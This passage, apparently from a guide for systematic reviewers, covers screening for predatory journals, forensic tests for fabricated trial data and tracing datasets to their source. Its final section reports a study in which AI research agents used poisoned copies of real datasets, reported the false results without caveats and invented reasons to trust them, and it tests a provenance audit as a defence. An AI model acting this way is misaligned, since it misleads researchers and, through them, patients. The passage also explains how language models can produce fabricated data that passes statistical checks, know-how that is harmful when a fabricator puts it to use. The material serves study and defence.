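Teams usually judge journals with lists. A blacklist contains journals or publishers that its compilers consider predatory. The best known is librarian Jeffrey Beall's list, called Beall's List, which has about 2,900 entries but is no longer actively maintained. Cabells sells access to another, with more than 20,000 journals. A whitelist contains journals that meet a standard. One example is the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which includes over 22,000. Many legitimate journals are on neither kind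 of list because they are new, regional or funded by subscriptions.

These lists can fail to catch hijacked journals. A hijacker copies the name and website of a real journal and collects fees from authors who think they are submitting to it. In 370 of the 455 cases listed in Retraction Watch's Hijacked Journal Checker, the fake site used the real journal's ISSN, the eight-digit number that identifies a journal. Looking up the number therefore returns the real journal's good record. A reviewer who is unsure should go to the genuine publisher's website, not the one linked from the paper, and check that the article is in its archive.

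Indexing in PubMed offers less protection than many people think. The US National Library of Medicine selects journals for MEDLINE, PubMed's largest part, but PubMed also contains papers from other journals, including manuscripts that authors deposit to meet funders' rules. All 2,202 retracted mill papers that Scancar and colleagues used came from PubMed, as did the 261,245 papers their model flagged.

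A good journal can publish a false study, as the ivermectin and MMR cases show. In the cancer study, Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley had the most flagged papers, although these were only around 10% of each publisher's papers. Sound studies that other journals rejected can also end up in predatory journals.

Excluding every study in a suspect journal could bias a review. Researchers often find it harder to publish trials that show no benefit, so some may end up in obscure journals. If a team removes those trials and keeps the positive ones from famous journals, the treatment will look better than it is. It is better to examine studies from suspect journals more closely than to exclude them because of where they were published.

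### How far journal lists agree

Checking 300 journals against several lists by hand takes many hours. *Aletheia-Probe* (Florath, 2026) introduced a free tool that automates this. A team exports its references, and the tool looks up each journal on whitelists and blacklists. It also checks for warning patterns, such as more than 1,000 papers a year or fewer than 0.5 citations per paper. Large reputable journals also publish more than 1,000 papers a year, so the tool gives such patterns less weight than a match on a list.

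The output shows what each source contained, where the sources conflicted, and the confidence level of the verdict. If there is too little information, the verdict is "unknown". Florath stresses that the tool assesses whether a journal is legitimate, not the quality of a study.

*Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale* (Florath, November 2026) reported a much larger test, covering the bibliographies of 167,727 papers posted in 2025 on arXiv, a free archive used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. The tool looked up the journal or conference of each reference in the authors' bibliography files in 22 sources, nine of which were lists of predatory outlets. Many authors keep uncited references in these files, so Florath then limited the analysis to the 8.7 million references that the papers cited.

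Florath counted suspect references in two ways. The broad count includes every reference whose journal matched at least one predatory list. The strict count includes only those for which the evidence from predatory lists outweighed the evidence that the journal was legitimate.

| Count | Suspect references | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Broad | 5,911 | 0.068% of all cited references |
| Strict | 2,197 | 0.051% of the 4.3 million references with a confident journal match |

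The percentages look closer than the counts because their denominators differ. The strict count is 0.025% of all cited references, while 1.15% of the papers that cited anything had at least one strictly suspect reference. These rates can't be applied to medicine. They also depend on how many of the 2.3 million references the tool couldn't confidently match are predatory. If 1% of those were, the strict count would be 11 times as large.

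The disagreement between lists is more useful to a review team. For each list of predatory journals, Florath calculated how often the references that matched it were still judged predatory when that list was ignored.

| Predatory list | References matched | Still predatory without this list |
|---|---|---|
| KSCIEN, publishers | 102 | 98.0% |
| Beall's List | 2,320 | 63.6% |
| KSCIEN, individual journals | 2,202 | 61.9% |
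| Algerian government list | 4,125 | 19.8% |
| India's UGC-CARE, cloned journals (Group II) | 229 | 2.2% |

A list that agrees little with others may still be right, because it may include bad journals that the others missed. But the Algerian list wrongly matched 1,719 references to the *Journal of Scientific Computing*, a respectable Springer Nature title. No other predatory list matched them. The entry appears to refer to a clone with the same name. A team that relied on this list alone would have suspected all 1,719 references, although they were all to the real journal.

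Florath found that 534 (19.6%) of the 2,723 references that first received a strict verdict had been matched to the wrong journal's record, and removed the faulty evidence. Half of the 2,723 had no ISSN to check, so other mistakes may remain. Florath also developed the tool, so an independent test would be valuable.

The tool's verdicts of "legitimate" are not very reliable either. DOAJ has removed thousands of journals for failing to follow its standards. Of those that matched no predatory list, the tool still rated 67.4% as legitimate, mostly because other databases include them. Removal from DOAJ doesn't make a journal predatory, but a reviewer shouldn't trust these journals without checking them.

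Other methods have similar weaknesses. Florath cites an AI model that looks for questionable open-access journals but wrongly flagged about 24% of acceptable ones. Most checklists for assessing a journal take five minutes or less, but a 2021 study found that none of the four described as evidence-based had been tested for reliability or validity.

The best approach for a typical review is probably to run a tool like Aletheia-Probe and check each suspect journal by hand. The team should compare the ISSN and website on the list with those of the journal it is assessing, and record the date of the check, since lists change.

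### The objection that screening is unfair

Screening may penalise researchers in poorer countries, at small institutions or with limited English. Sabel and colleagues found that a rule based only on private email addresses and hospital affiliations caught 85% of known fakes. The same rule would also flag every honest hospital doctor who uses a Gmail account, perhaps because the hospital doesn't provide one. Florath warns that when screening relies on journal lists, researchers in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe will see more "unknown" verdicts for legitimate local journals.

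A screening tool whose error rates differ between groups of researchers can do harm even when fraud is equally common in each group. Suppose two groups each write 1,000 papers, and 3% of each group's papers come from paper mills. If the tool wrongly flags 2% of genuine papers in the first group and 10% in the second, it will flag about 19 genuine papers in the first and 97 in the second.

Mills find more customers in countries where pressure to publish is intense, and retracted mill papers come disproportionately from China. Even an accurate tool would therefore flag more Chinese papers, but that doesn't show that a particular tool is equally accurate for papers from every country.

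Scancar and colleagues argue that a model biased against Chinese authors would not let so many of their papers through. Of the mill papers that their model missed, 90% had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all the test papers. This comparison is misleading. Half of the test papers were genuine controls, very few of them Chinese, so about nine in ten of the mill papers must have come from China. About 90% of the missed papers would therefore be Chinese even if the model ignored nationality. A fair test would measure how often the model flags genuine Chinese papers, and Scancar and colleagues suggest checking a larger and more varied set of them.

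An honest author loses little when a review team treats a flag only as a reason to look more closely. But an author may lose months if a journal delays a flagged submission and never explains why. Leaving paper mills alone also harms honest researchers in heavily affected countries, because readers begin to distrust all research from those countries.

Review teams can reduce the unfairness by relying on evidence in the paper itself, such as a wrong gene sequence, rather than on details like an author's email address, which isn't evidence about the data. Teams should also be careful with arguments about who is qualified to study what. The *Frontiers in Medicine* editorial raises the concern that authors outside the US health system may write papers on US data that lack relevance to care or policy there. That could make a paper less useful, but it isn't a reason to think the paper is false.

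Awkward English is an unreliable sign too, and so is English polished by AI, which is now very common. Kousha and Thelwall (2025), in *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?*, found forms of "underscore", a word that language models favour, in about 20% of papers in PubMed Central in 2024, up from 3.6% in 2022. They welcome researchers' growing use of these models because it makes publishing easier for people who don't speak English.

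### How mills adapt

Language models remove several of the old signs of paper-mill work. A chatbot can reword copied text without the errors of crude synonym software, such as "bosom peril" for "breast cancer". It can also reword the abstract for each customer, which hides the template, and the manuscript for each journal, which makes duplicate submissions harder to match. Image generators can produce new pictures, so software that checks for copied images finds nothing.

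There may already be signs of this shift. The number of cancer papers that Scancar and colleagues' model flagged each year rose exponentially until 2022 and then fell slightly. The researchers suggest that publishers may be stopping more fakes, that mills may have changed their templates, or that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. The data can't show which explanation is right, and only the first would be an improvement.

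The model's measured accuracy may also be out of date. The papers on the image experts' lists were mostly from around 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so the 87% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the model detects papers that mills have since written with chatbots. Anyone using such a classifier should ask for its results on recent papers and expect to retrain it regularly.

Publishers try to slow paper mills' adaptation by keeping their detection methods secret. *Frontiers in Medicine* doesn't reveal which signals it uses, and the journals testing the cancer model don't tell authors when it flags their papers. Secrecy probably helps for a while, but it prevents outsiders from measuring the error rates and honest authors from challenging a mistake.

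The signs of a paper-mill product most likely to remain useful are those that the mill cannot remove by rewriting the text. A mill sells authorship to strangers, so the author list may look odd even if the paper reads well. It also has no original records of the experiment. According to Times Higher Education, publishers are working with the makers of machines that produce Western blots, a common test for proteins, to make the results easier to verify. For a review team, this means spending less effort on a paper's style and more on whether its data exist and make sense.

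## Testing whether a trial's data are genuine

A review team can check whether a trial's published account is possible, even though it can rarely visit the hospital where the trial took place. INSPECT-SR provides a fixed set of questions for checking a single randomised trial, some of which can be answered with arithmetic alone. The most revealing evidence is the individual participant data (the trial's records for each patient), but most teams never see it.

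### How INSPECT-SR works

The reviewer answers up to 21 questions with "yes", "no", "unclear" or "not applicable". A "yes" always points to a possible problem.

| Domain | What the reviewer looks for |
|---|---|
| Post-publication notices (3 checks) | A retraction; an expression of concern or similar notice; notices on the team's other studies |
| Conduct, governance and transparency (5 checks) | Doubtful ethical approval; late or missing registration; differences between the registration and the paper; implausible recruitment; methods too ambitious for the reported resources |
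| Text and figures (2 checks) | Copied text or tables, or text that doesn't fit the study; manipulated or duplicated figures |
| Results (11 checks) | Data that conflict with the eligibility criteria; group sizes that don't suit the allocation method; implausible baseline data; disagreement between text, tables and figures; implausible losses to follow-up; participant numbers that don't add up; implausible outcomes; impossible means or variances; statistical errors; other contradictions; differences between papers on the same trial |

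After each domain, the reviewer records no concerns, some concerns or serious concerns, and then judges the trial as a whole. Wilkinson and colleagues deliberately set no threshold of "yes" answers for any judgement. The overall judgement should normally be at least as severe as the worst domain judgement, and some concerns in several domains can add up to serious concerns overall. A reviewer who finds a retraction can usually stop there. Two people should assess each trial independently and then agree on the judgements, and it helps if one knows the clinical subject.

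The invented trial of drug X had a low risk of bias, but it would do worse on a check of whether its data are genuine. Suppose its author claims to have recruited 600 patients in 18 months at a hospital that performs 250 hip operations a year. Even if every patient had agreed to take part, recruitment would have taken more than two years. All 600 patients also have a recorded outcome, which is surprising for older people recovering from surgery. The equal groups of 300 are harder to interpret. Assigning each patient by the equivalent of a coin toss would produce an exact split only about 3% of the time, but many trials randomise in blocks that keep the groups equal.

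The developers reduced 76 possible checks to 69. They then ran a Delphi survey, in which experts score each item, see how the others scored it and score it again. A check passed if at least 80% of participants gave it 7 or more out of 9 for usefulness. Twenty-nine checks passed, and consensus meetings cut these to 21. Forty people then tried the draft tool, and 37 thought their judgements were reasonable.

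This process shows that experts agree on the checks, but not how often the checks catch a false trial or cast doubt on a sound one. Wilkinson and colleagues advise against measuring the tool's accuracy by comparing its judgements with retractions, because journals' decisions to retract are partly arbitrary. The objection is fair, but it leaves the tool's error rates unknown.

The paper describing INSPECT-SR still appears to be a preprint as of December 2026, more than a year after its release. Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence* reported that the tool had gone forward for formal Cochrane endorsement, with details due before the end of 2025. Cochrane doesn't seem to have announced a decision yet, but it does support the tool in practice and hosted a training session on it in March 2026. An extension for individual participant data, INSPECT-IPD, was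 in development in 2025. Teams that hold such data can already use a separate checklist, the IPD Integrity Tool.

Early users have not always followed the tool's instructions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis evaluating the effect of exercise* rated eight of its 17 trials "unclear" overall, which is not one of the tool's three judgements. *Fortified Human Milk Compared with Unfortified Human Milk* raised substantial concerns about one trial partly because staff could have known which group the next patient would join. This problem, a lack of allocation concealment, belongs in the risk-of-bias assessment.

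### The trial run on Cochrane reviews

Before choosing the final checks, the project team had assessors apply 72 candidate checks to 95 trials from 50 Cochrane reviews. As mentioned earlier, the assessors had some concerns about 25% of the trials and serious concerns about 6%. Removing these 30 trials left 11 of the 50 meta-analyses (22%) with no trials. The effect on a typical review would be smaller, because the team had selected meta-analyses with five trials or fewer, and more than half had only one trial.

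Assessing a trial took more than three hours in 42% of cases, too long for routine use. This was one reason for cutting the list.

The assessors' concerns didn't match the trials' risk-of-bias ratings. The only association was in the unexpected direction, with assessors raising concerns less often about trials rated high risk for allocation concealment than about the others. This fits the idea that a fabricator can simply describe good methods. The team found no clear relation with GRADE ratings either, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

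The team warned that some of the suspicion was probably unwarranted. They found that 28% of trials failed or possibly failed a check on whether the groups' baseline measurements varied by similar amounts, but the recommended test gives too many false alarms when a variable is skewed, as length of hospital stay usually is. Similarly, 21% failed or possibly failed a check on statistical results, but recalculating a p-value from rounded figures often gives a slightly different answer. The assessors also had little or no familiarity with the topics of 23 of the 50 reviews. The true share of doubtful trials could therefore be well below 31%, although the checks could also have missed convincing forgeries.

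### Cochrane's policy and an earlier tool

Since 2021, Cochrane's policy has been to keep potentially problematic trials out of its reviews. It considers a study problematic if there are serious questions about the trustworthiness of its data or findings, whether or not a journal has retracted it. Cochrane also recommends reporting suspect studies to the journal that published them, and encourages review authors to update their reviews and apply a tool such as INSPECT-SR. In a sample of Cochrane reviews updated in 2022, only 3% used a trustworthiness tool.

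One of the earlier tools is the Research Integrity Assessment (RIA), which Cochrane's ivermectin review team developed for the review's first update. Reviewers check six topics in order: retraction, registration, ethical approval, authorship, reporting of methods, and plausibility of results. They exclude a trial if it clearly fails on a critical point. If a question remains open, they classify the trial as "awaiting classification", so the review lists it but leaves it out of the analysis. In the ivermectin update, reviewers used the tool to exclude more than 40% of the studies.

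The two tools differ most over registration. RIA excludes any trial that was not registered before the first patient enrolled, while INSPECT-SR treats late registration as one concern among many. RIA's rule has some basis because registries are supposed to get third-party confirmation that a trial exists, but it is very strict. Of the 95 Cochrane trials, 56% failed or possibly failed the check for prospective registration, whereas the assessors doubted the authenticity of 31%.

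Registration may not separate good trials from bad ones. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, studied 209 trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia* and found registrations for 94% of the problematic trials and 93% of the others. The check might work better in other fields or earlier years, when fewer investigators registered their trials.

RIA is much more lenient about implausible numbers. *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials* describes its use on trials from COVID-19 reviews. Reviewers excluded no trials for implausible methods or results, but left 28 awaiting classification for each reason. According to the paper, this caution was deliberate, and reviewers lack standard procedures for testing whether data are plausible. Some of the statistical checks in INSPECT-SR partly meet this need.

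### Means that cannot occur

The simplest numerical check is the GRIM test, which *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* describes as checking whether a reported mean is mathematically possible for the sample size. Suppose a paper reports that 20 patients rated their pain in whole numbers and had a mean score of 3.47. The scores must add up to a whole number, but a mean of 3.47 would require a total of 69.4. Totals of 69 and 70, the nearest possible, give means of 3.45 and 3.50, so the reported mean is impossible.

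With 20 patients, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal endings can occur, so a mean made up at random would fail the test 80% of the time. For *n* patients, where *n* is below 100, the chance of failure is 1 − *n*/100. With 60 patients, one such mean has a 40% chance of failing, but the chance that at least one of five would fail is 92%. With 100 patients or more, every two-decimal mean is possible, so the test cannot detect a made-up one.

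Standard deviations, too, can take only certain values. If the 20 scores total 69, the sum of their squares must be an odd whole number. Two neighbouring possible sums are 259 and 261, which give standard deviations of 1.05 and 1.10. A reported standard deviation of 1.08 is therefore wrong, even if the reported mean is possible.

An impossible mean can have an innocent cause. If one of the 20 patients skipped the question, the total could be 66 from 19 patients, and 66/19 is 3.47. The scale may also allow half points, or each patient's score may be the average of several questions. With five questions per patient, the mean can move in steps of 0.01, so the test doesn't work. A reviewer should check how many patients answered and how the scale works, and then ask the authors. If only one of 30 means fails, a typing mistake is more likely than fraud.

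### Groups that are too alike or too different

Most trial reports start with a baseline table, which compares the groups before treatment on characteristics such as age and weight. In a properly randomised trial, the groups differ only by chance, so statisticians can calculate how large the differences should be. John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, developed a widely used test based on this idea.

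Suppose each group has 50 patients and the standard deviation of age is 10 years. The standard error of the difference in mean age is 10 × √(2/50), or 2 years. The two means will differ by less than 0.25 years in about one trial in ten, so one such match is unremarkable. But if the table lists six unrelated characteristics and the groups match that closely on all six, chance is a much less plausible explanation.

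Carlisle's method combines the characteristics into one probability. A one-in-ten result corresponds to a *z*-score of −1.28, so for six of them:

combined *z* = 6 × (−1.28) / √6 = −3.14

Groups this similar would occur by chance in about one trial in 1,200. The same calculation detects groups that are too different, which produce a large positive *z*.

The formula assumes that the characteristics are independent, but heavier patients also tend to have larger waists and higher blood pressure. If the average correlation between the six results is *r*, the divisor changes from √6 to √(6 + 30*r*). At a correlation of 0.4 the probability rises from 0.0008 to 0.035, and at 0.8 it rises to 0.08, which would not be suspicious.

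A labelling mistake can have an even larger effect. In this example, the standard error of each group's mean age is about 1.4 years. If the authors report that figure as the standard deviation, the test treats the patients as far more alike in age than they were. An ordinary difference of 2 years between the groups then appears to be seven standard errors. The opposite mistake makes the groups look too similar. Rounding also matters, because two groups with reported mean ages of 74 may differ by almost a year. Carlisle's method uses simulations to allow for this.

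*Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) applied the method to 568 trials that PubMed added in February 2022. It counted a trial as extreme if its result fell in the most similar 5% or the most different 5% expected by chance.

| Analysis | Too alike | Too different | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 5% | 5% | 10% |
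| Main result | 7.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| After allowing for mislabelled standard errors | 6.3% | 14.3% | 20.6% |
| Assuming a correlation of 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% | 17.1% |
| Assuming a correlation of 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% | 9.2% |

Klang and Olsson write in their abstract that the excess indicates problems with randomisation. Their results could also have a more ordinary explanation, correlation between the characteristics in a table. Correlation distorts the test more when a table has many characteristics, and 34.6% of the trials with more than seven were extreme, compared with 18.9% of the rest. But Klang and Olsson consider a correlation of 0.8 between all the characteristics unlikely, and 9.3% of trials had differences so large that chance would produce them in only 0.1% of trials. Some of those trials probably have serious errors, but the test cannot show which ones or why.

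The test has been most powerful when investigators combined many trials by one researcher. Klang and Olsson recount that Carlisle's 2012 analysis of one such series led to an investigation and the retraction of 172 papers. The test can also expose honest mistakes. The journal investigated the Mediterranean diet trial because its baseline probability was below 10⁻²¹, and its authors corrected and republished it.

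For a single trial, a reviewer should use a strict threshold, because in a review of 40 sound trials, four would meet Klang and Olsson's standard for an extreme result by chance alone. A normal result is also weak evidence that a trial is genuine. Levayer and colleagues used baseline tables to argue that readers can generally assume trials in certain spine journals are genuine, but *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* argues that published data cannot establish whether fraud is present or absent.

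### What participants' records reveal

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) provides the best evidence on how much a published summary can hide. Carlisle, an editor at the journal, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted between February 2017 and March 2020, and obtained the spreadsheet of participants' data for 153. He counted data as false if they included copied figures, duplicated rows, impossible values or wrong calculations. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought a journal would have retracted it had the flaws been found after publication.

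| What Carlisle could examine | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' records (153 trials) | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summary data only (373 trials) | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

The 26% includes trials ruined by either lying or incompetence, which Carlisle called "zombies". *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* wrongly reports it as a fabrication rate.

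The comparison was not a controlled experiment, because until March 2019 Carlisle asked for records only when a trial already looked suspicious. After that, the journal routinely requested them for trials from seven countries that submitted many, and about 43% of the trials with records still had false data. Differences between countries don't explain the gap either. Among trials from mainland China, he found false data in 27 of the 56 with records and in one of the 40 without. A more serious weakness is that Carlisle made every judgement himself, knowing who the authors were, and he acknowledges that he may have been biased against certain countries.

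A trial's spreadsheet reveals more than its paper because it contains much more data. The median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells, whereas a typical paper gives about ten baseline means and standard deviations. Carlisle coloured the cells by value to expose repetition, looked for sequences that recurred within a column, and compared the spreadsheet's averages with those in the manuscript. In one file, he found copied blocks of patients only after sorting 536 rows by age, height and weight. Three trials by the same authors shared some participants, with details such as age or weight changed.

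Summary data occasionally show that a trial's data are not genuine. One paper reported 32 percentages for groups of 100 patients, and all of them were even. If odd and even counts were equally likely, the chance of that would be about one in four billion.

The baseline test missed most of the trials with false data. Carlisle found false data in 73 trials, but 61 of them had an unremarkable baseline table, with a probability above 0.01. Only 12 of the 25 trials below that threshold had false data. These figures may overstate the test's performance, because low probabilities had prompted most of his early requests for records.

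Bramley and colleagues re-examined trials from the final year of this period. The journal had classed 35 of the 209 trials as problematic and had participants' records for all 35. Those 35 trials all came from single centres and tended to have fewer authors, but nothing in the manuscripts reliably distinguished them from the rest. Their risk-of-bias ratings were no worse than those of trials with milder problems.

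When Carlisle had only the manuscript, he detected about one in 30 zombies, assuming they were as common among those trials as among the trials with records. INSPECT-SR includes more checks than he used and may do better, but a judgement of "no concerns" based on a published paper is still only weak evidence that the data are genuine. A team with limited time should request the records for the trials that carry the most weight in the meta-analysis. At least 24 of the trials with false data were later published, including 15 zombies, so rejection by one journal doesn't keep a trial out of the literature.

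### Data invented by a language model

Many of the signs that Carlisle found come from inventing data by hand, which is tedious and encourages copying. A language model removes most of this work. The user specifies the group sizes, average values and treatment effect, and the model produces a row for every imaginary patient, either by writing the values itself or by writing a short program that draws them at random.

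*Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. Given only a verbal description, the model produced realistic records of surgical patients. When the researchers also supplied summary statistics from VitalDB, a real database of patients undergoing surgery, the invented data closely matched the real data. However, the researchers were testing whether such data could be useful, and data that resemble a real database could still fail a forensic examination.

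There is little evidence on how well forensic tests detect AI-fabricated datasets. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model's Ability to Synthesize a Health Science Master's*, researchers used ChatGPT to invent data for an example thesis. The result looked credible, but they noted that a close reader might notice unrealistic distributions in several variables. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

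Some tests will stop working when fabricators use a program to generate the data for each patient. If a fabricator starts with a complete spreadsheet and calculates the paper's averages and p-values from it, every mean will pass the GRIM test and every p-value will be correct. If the program also assigns the imaginary patients to groups at random, the baseline table will look like one from a genuine randomized trial. Copied blocks of rows will be rare.

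Relationships between measurements are harder to fake. In real patients, kidney function declines with age, blood tests on successive days resemble each other, and sicker people miss more appointments. A program that generates each column separately won't reproduce these patterns, although a careful fabricator can ask an AI model to include them. The fabricator can't change facts outside the file, such as the number of operations the hospital performs or the date the trial was registered. The governance questions in INSPECT-SR may therefore become more useful as the statistical ones become easier to pass.

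A fabricator could also use INSPECT-SR to avoid mistakes. Wilkinson and colleagues expect the tool to detect and deter far more fakes than it helps to create, but they have no data on this yet.

### Whether AI can do the checking

The bayesma package automates four of the 21 INSPECT-SR checks. These four cover baseline data, participant numbers, impossible means and p-values, and people have to answer the other 17. A language model could find the relevant numbers in a paper and pass them to such a program, as long as someone checks that it copied them correctly.

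Very few published studies have evaluated AI for the full assessment. As of late 2026, none seems to have reported how accurately a language model applies INSPECT-SR, although a UK research grant is funding work on the idea. Buyers should therefore ask anyone selling an automated trustworthiness rating for test results.

The closest evidence is on an easier task, checking whether trial reports follow CONSORT, the standard list of what such a report should contain. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025) tested how well language models do this. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1, had a kappa of 0.28 with expert judgements, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The models often mislabelled missing information as "not applicable", and they could not reliably detect omissions or flaws in the methods.

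Those models are now more than a year old, and current ones may do considerably better. But a complete report can still describe a trial that never took place. Judging whether one hospital could have recruited 600 patients, for example, requires local knowledge that may not be in the paper. For now, a reviewer can use a model to suggest problems to look into, but shouldn't conclude that the data are genuine because the model finds none.

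### Excluding a trial without proof of fraud

Reviewers almost never have proof that someone invented a trial. They have to decide what to do with one that looks wrong, and researchers disagree about how much evidence should be enough.

The case for excluding such trials is that they can harm patients. Wilkinson and colleagues report that NICE, the body that writes guidelines for England's health service, reversed a recommendation on the fetal pillow, an inflatable device for difficult caesarean births, after a journal retracted a trial of the device. The trial appeared to contain statistical anomalies, some of them in the abstract, and a trustworthiness check might have excluded it from the start. *Research integrity within systematic reviews* argues that unreliable studies in reviews are almost certainly harming patients every day, although it doesn't measure that harm.

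Excluding suspect trials often changes a review's conclusions. *Publishers' Response to Post-Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health* cites an assessment of 374 trials in 18 Cochrane reviews, in which 95 trials (25%) merited exclusion. Leaving them out made an important difference to the conclusions or implications of six reviews. Weeks, Cuthbert and Alfirevic, in *Trustworthiness assessment as an inclusion criterion for systematic reviews*, also found that exclusion affected the conclusions of a third of reviews. Alfirevic worked on both projects, so the two findings may not be independent.

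Some researchers would go further and exclude small trials. Roberts and Ker (2016), in *Cochrane*, propose this so that reviewers have time to authenticate the large ones. A BMJ blog post reports a proposal to discard small single-centre trials. This would save work, and the problematic trials at *Anaesthesia* did all come from single centres. But half of the 95 Cochrane trials had 71 participants or fewer, so a size limit of 100 would remove most of them, including many that raised no concerns, and would still keep the invented trial of drug X.

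Excluding suspect trials can punish honest researchers. A mean may be impossible because of a typing error, and an investigator in a poorly funded hospital may have registered a genuine trial late. Strict rules can also leave very little evidence. *Intrauterine human chorionic gonadotropin administration before embryo transfer (IHABT)*, a review of a fertility treatment, applied an earlier checklist, TRACT, to 14 trials that had full reports but no participants' records. All 14 failed, often because they were registered late or not at all, but it is very unlikely that all of them were fabricated.

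Much of the disagreement comes from treating exclusion as an accusation. A journal or university needs strong evidence of what someone did before punishing them for fraud, but a reviewer only has to decide whether the numbers are reliable enough to influence patients' treatment. Even critics of fraud claims in spine research say that the reason for a problem matters little to readers, who mainly care whether the publication is reliable. Waiting for an official finding is also impractical. Carlisle reports that *Anaesthesia* had great difficulty persuading institutions to investigate suspicious trials, and that one investigation was still unfinished more than a year after the journal requested it.

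Reviewers should first ask the trial's authors a specific question, such as how many patients completed the pain scale. Reviewers can also reasonably request the participants' records, but a refusal doesn't prove that the data are fabricated, since ethics rules or lost files can prevent sharing. The deadline for replies should be the same for every trial, whatever its result or country.

The team should keep the trial if the authors give a convincing explanation, and exclude it if they don't reply and the concern is serious. "Awaiting classification" suits a trial with an important question that somebody may still answer, for example because a journal is investigating the trial. This category avoids a final verdict, but it leaves the trial out of the pooled effect, as exclusion would. A trial could stay in that category for years, so the team should say what would resolve the question and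 when it will check again.

For lesser concerns, a sensitivity analysis is better than exclusion. Reviewers should publish the specific fault behind any exclusion, such as a mean that 20 whole-number scores cannot produce, so that readers can check it and the trial's authors can respond.

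## Tracing datasets and references to their source

Provenance is the record of where a paper, dataset or reference came from and who vouches for it. An AI research agent is a language model that searches, downloads files and runs analyses by itself. Provenance matters more when an agent does part of the work, because it may use a dataset that nobody on the team chose or cite a paper that doesn't exist. Forensic tests can find impossible numbers in a file, but a skilfully altered copy of a real dataset may not contain any. A reviewer can still check whether the file matches the one its creators released.

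### Altered copies of real datasets

In *Distributed Denial of Science*, Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) tested what AI agents do when they come across an altered copy of a real dataset. They chose five topics: discrimination in hiring, immigration and fertility in Europe, traffic stops in Philadelphia, the safety of self-driving cars, and the effect of generative AI on motivation. The hiring dataset was the closest to evidence synthesis because it came from a meta-analysis and each row described a published study.

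For each topic, the team made two altered copies of the genuine data, with misleading descriptions. One copy contradicted the original finding and the other exaggerated it. The team kept the copies in private repositories that looked public to the agents, so the false data never reached anyone else.

The agents Gemini CLI (running Gemini 3.1 Pro), Codex (GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (Claude Opus 4.7) then received ordinary research requests. The researcher who wrote the requests had not altered the data, and no request mentioned a dataset. Each request came in a short neutral version, a version with some guidance on methods, and a longer version that asked for critical analysis. Five repeats of each combination gave 450 runs.

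The agents retrieved the altered copy in 84.2% of runs. The final report presented false results with no caveat in 49.6% of runs, and with some doubt in another 9.8%. Agents flagged a problem with the data in only 6.0% of runs, and they usually attributed it to poor methods, not manipulation. It made no clear difference whether the copy contradicted the real finding or exaggerated it.

Gemini presented the false results without a caveat in 62.0% of runs, Claude in 55.3% and Codex in 31.3%. Some agents also invented reasons to trust the altered copy. One stated that the study behind it was pre-registered, and another that a peer-reviewed paper had cited it, when the paper had cited only the original. Finding the original as well didn't always correct the error, because agents sometimes criticised it, repeating objections from the false description.

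Asking for critical analysis reduced the share of runs with a false conclusion from 61.3% with the short request to 26.7%. Detection stayed below 10% with every version of the request, so the improvement didn't come from agents noticing the manipulation. Gyevnár and colleagues attribute much of it to agents not retrieving the altered copy. But retrieval fell only from 90.7% to 76.7%, which would reduce the share of false conclusions to about 52%. Most of the remaining improvement probably came from agents deciding that the data didn't suit the question.

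### The provenance audit

The team then tested two defences in another 450 runs with the short requests. The first was a "scientist persona", an instruction to act as an honest, critical and statistically rigorous scientist. The second added a provenance audit to the persona.

| Result (150 runs each) | No defence | Persona | Persona and audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent used the altered data | 86.0% | 80.7% | 40.0% |
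| Report included false results, with or without a caveat | 77.3% | 55.3% | 8.7% |
| Agent flagged a problem | 8.0% | 30.7% | 77.3% |

Agents still reported false results without a caveat in 16.7% of runs with the persona, but in none with the audit, although they used the altered data in 40% of the audit runs. In most of those cases, the agent began analysing the file but kept the false results out of its report.

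The audit has five checks. The odds ratios measure how strongly a worse score on each one predicted that the agent would rate the altered dataset as high risk overall.

| Check | What the agent looks for | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Related datasets | Disagreement with other data on the same topic | 648 |
| Statistical anomalies | Impossible values or unnatural patterns | 145 |
| Referencing papers | A credible publication that uses the dataset | 33 |
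| Social markers | Downloads, stars and citations | 30 |
| Caution about poisoning | Signs that someone altered the data to mislead | Not reported |

Comparison with related datasets was the strongest predictor, but the agent based its overall rating on the five scores, so the odds ratios mainly show which checks it gave the most weight. Finding out which checks are necessary would require removing them one at a time, which Gyevnár and colleagues didn't do.

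The audit's success rate is also uncertain, because even with no failures in 150 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 2.5%. More importantly, nobody tried to get past the audit. An attacker who knew the five checks could prepare for them, and popularity counts are easy to inflate. The result is good evidence that the audit works against a simple attack, but little evidence of how it would perform against a determined attacker.

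The private repositories are another limitation. Agents reached them through a search tool that the researchers had written, and were told to try it first. An altered copy might be harder to find on the open web. Gyevnár and colleagues think this setup had little effect, because the tool also returned many genuine datasets and agents still looked for data in a few runs without the instruction. None of the topics was medical, so the rates may differ for clinical data.

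The audit advised against using a genuine dataset in only three cases (2.0%), each time because of real oddities in the data. Its detection rate rose from 77% to 96% when a problem flagged by any one of the three agents counted as a detection, although false alarms would probably rise too.

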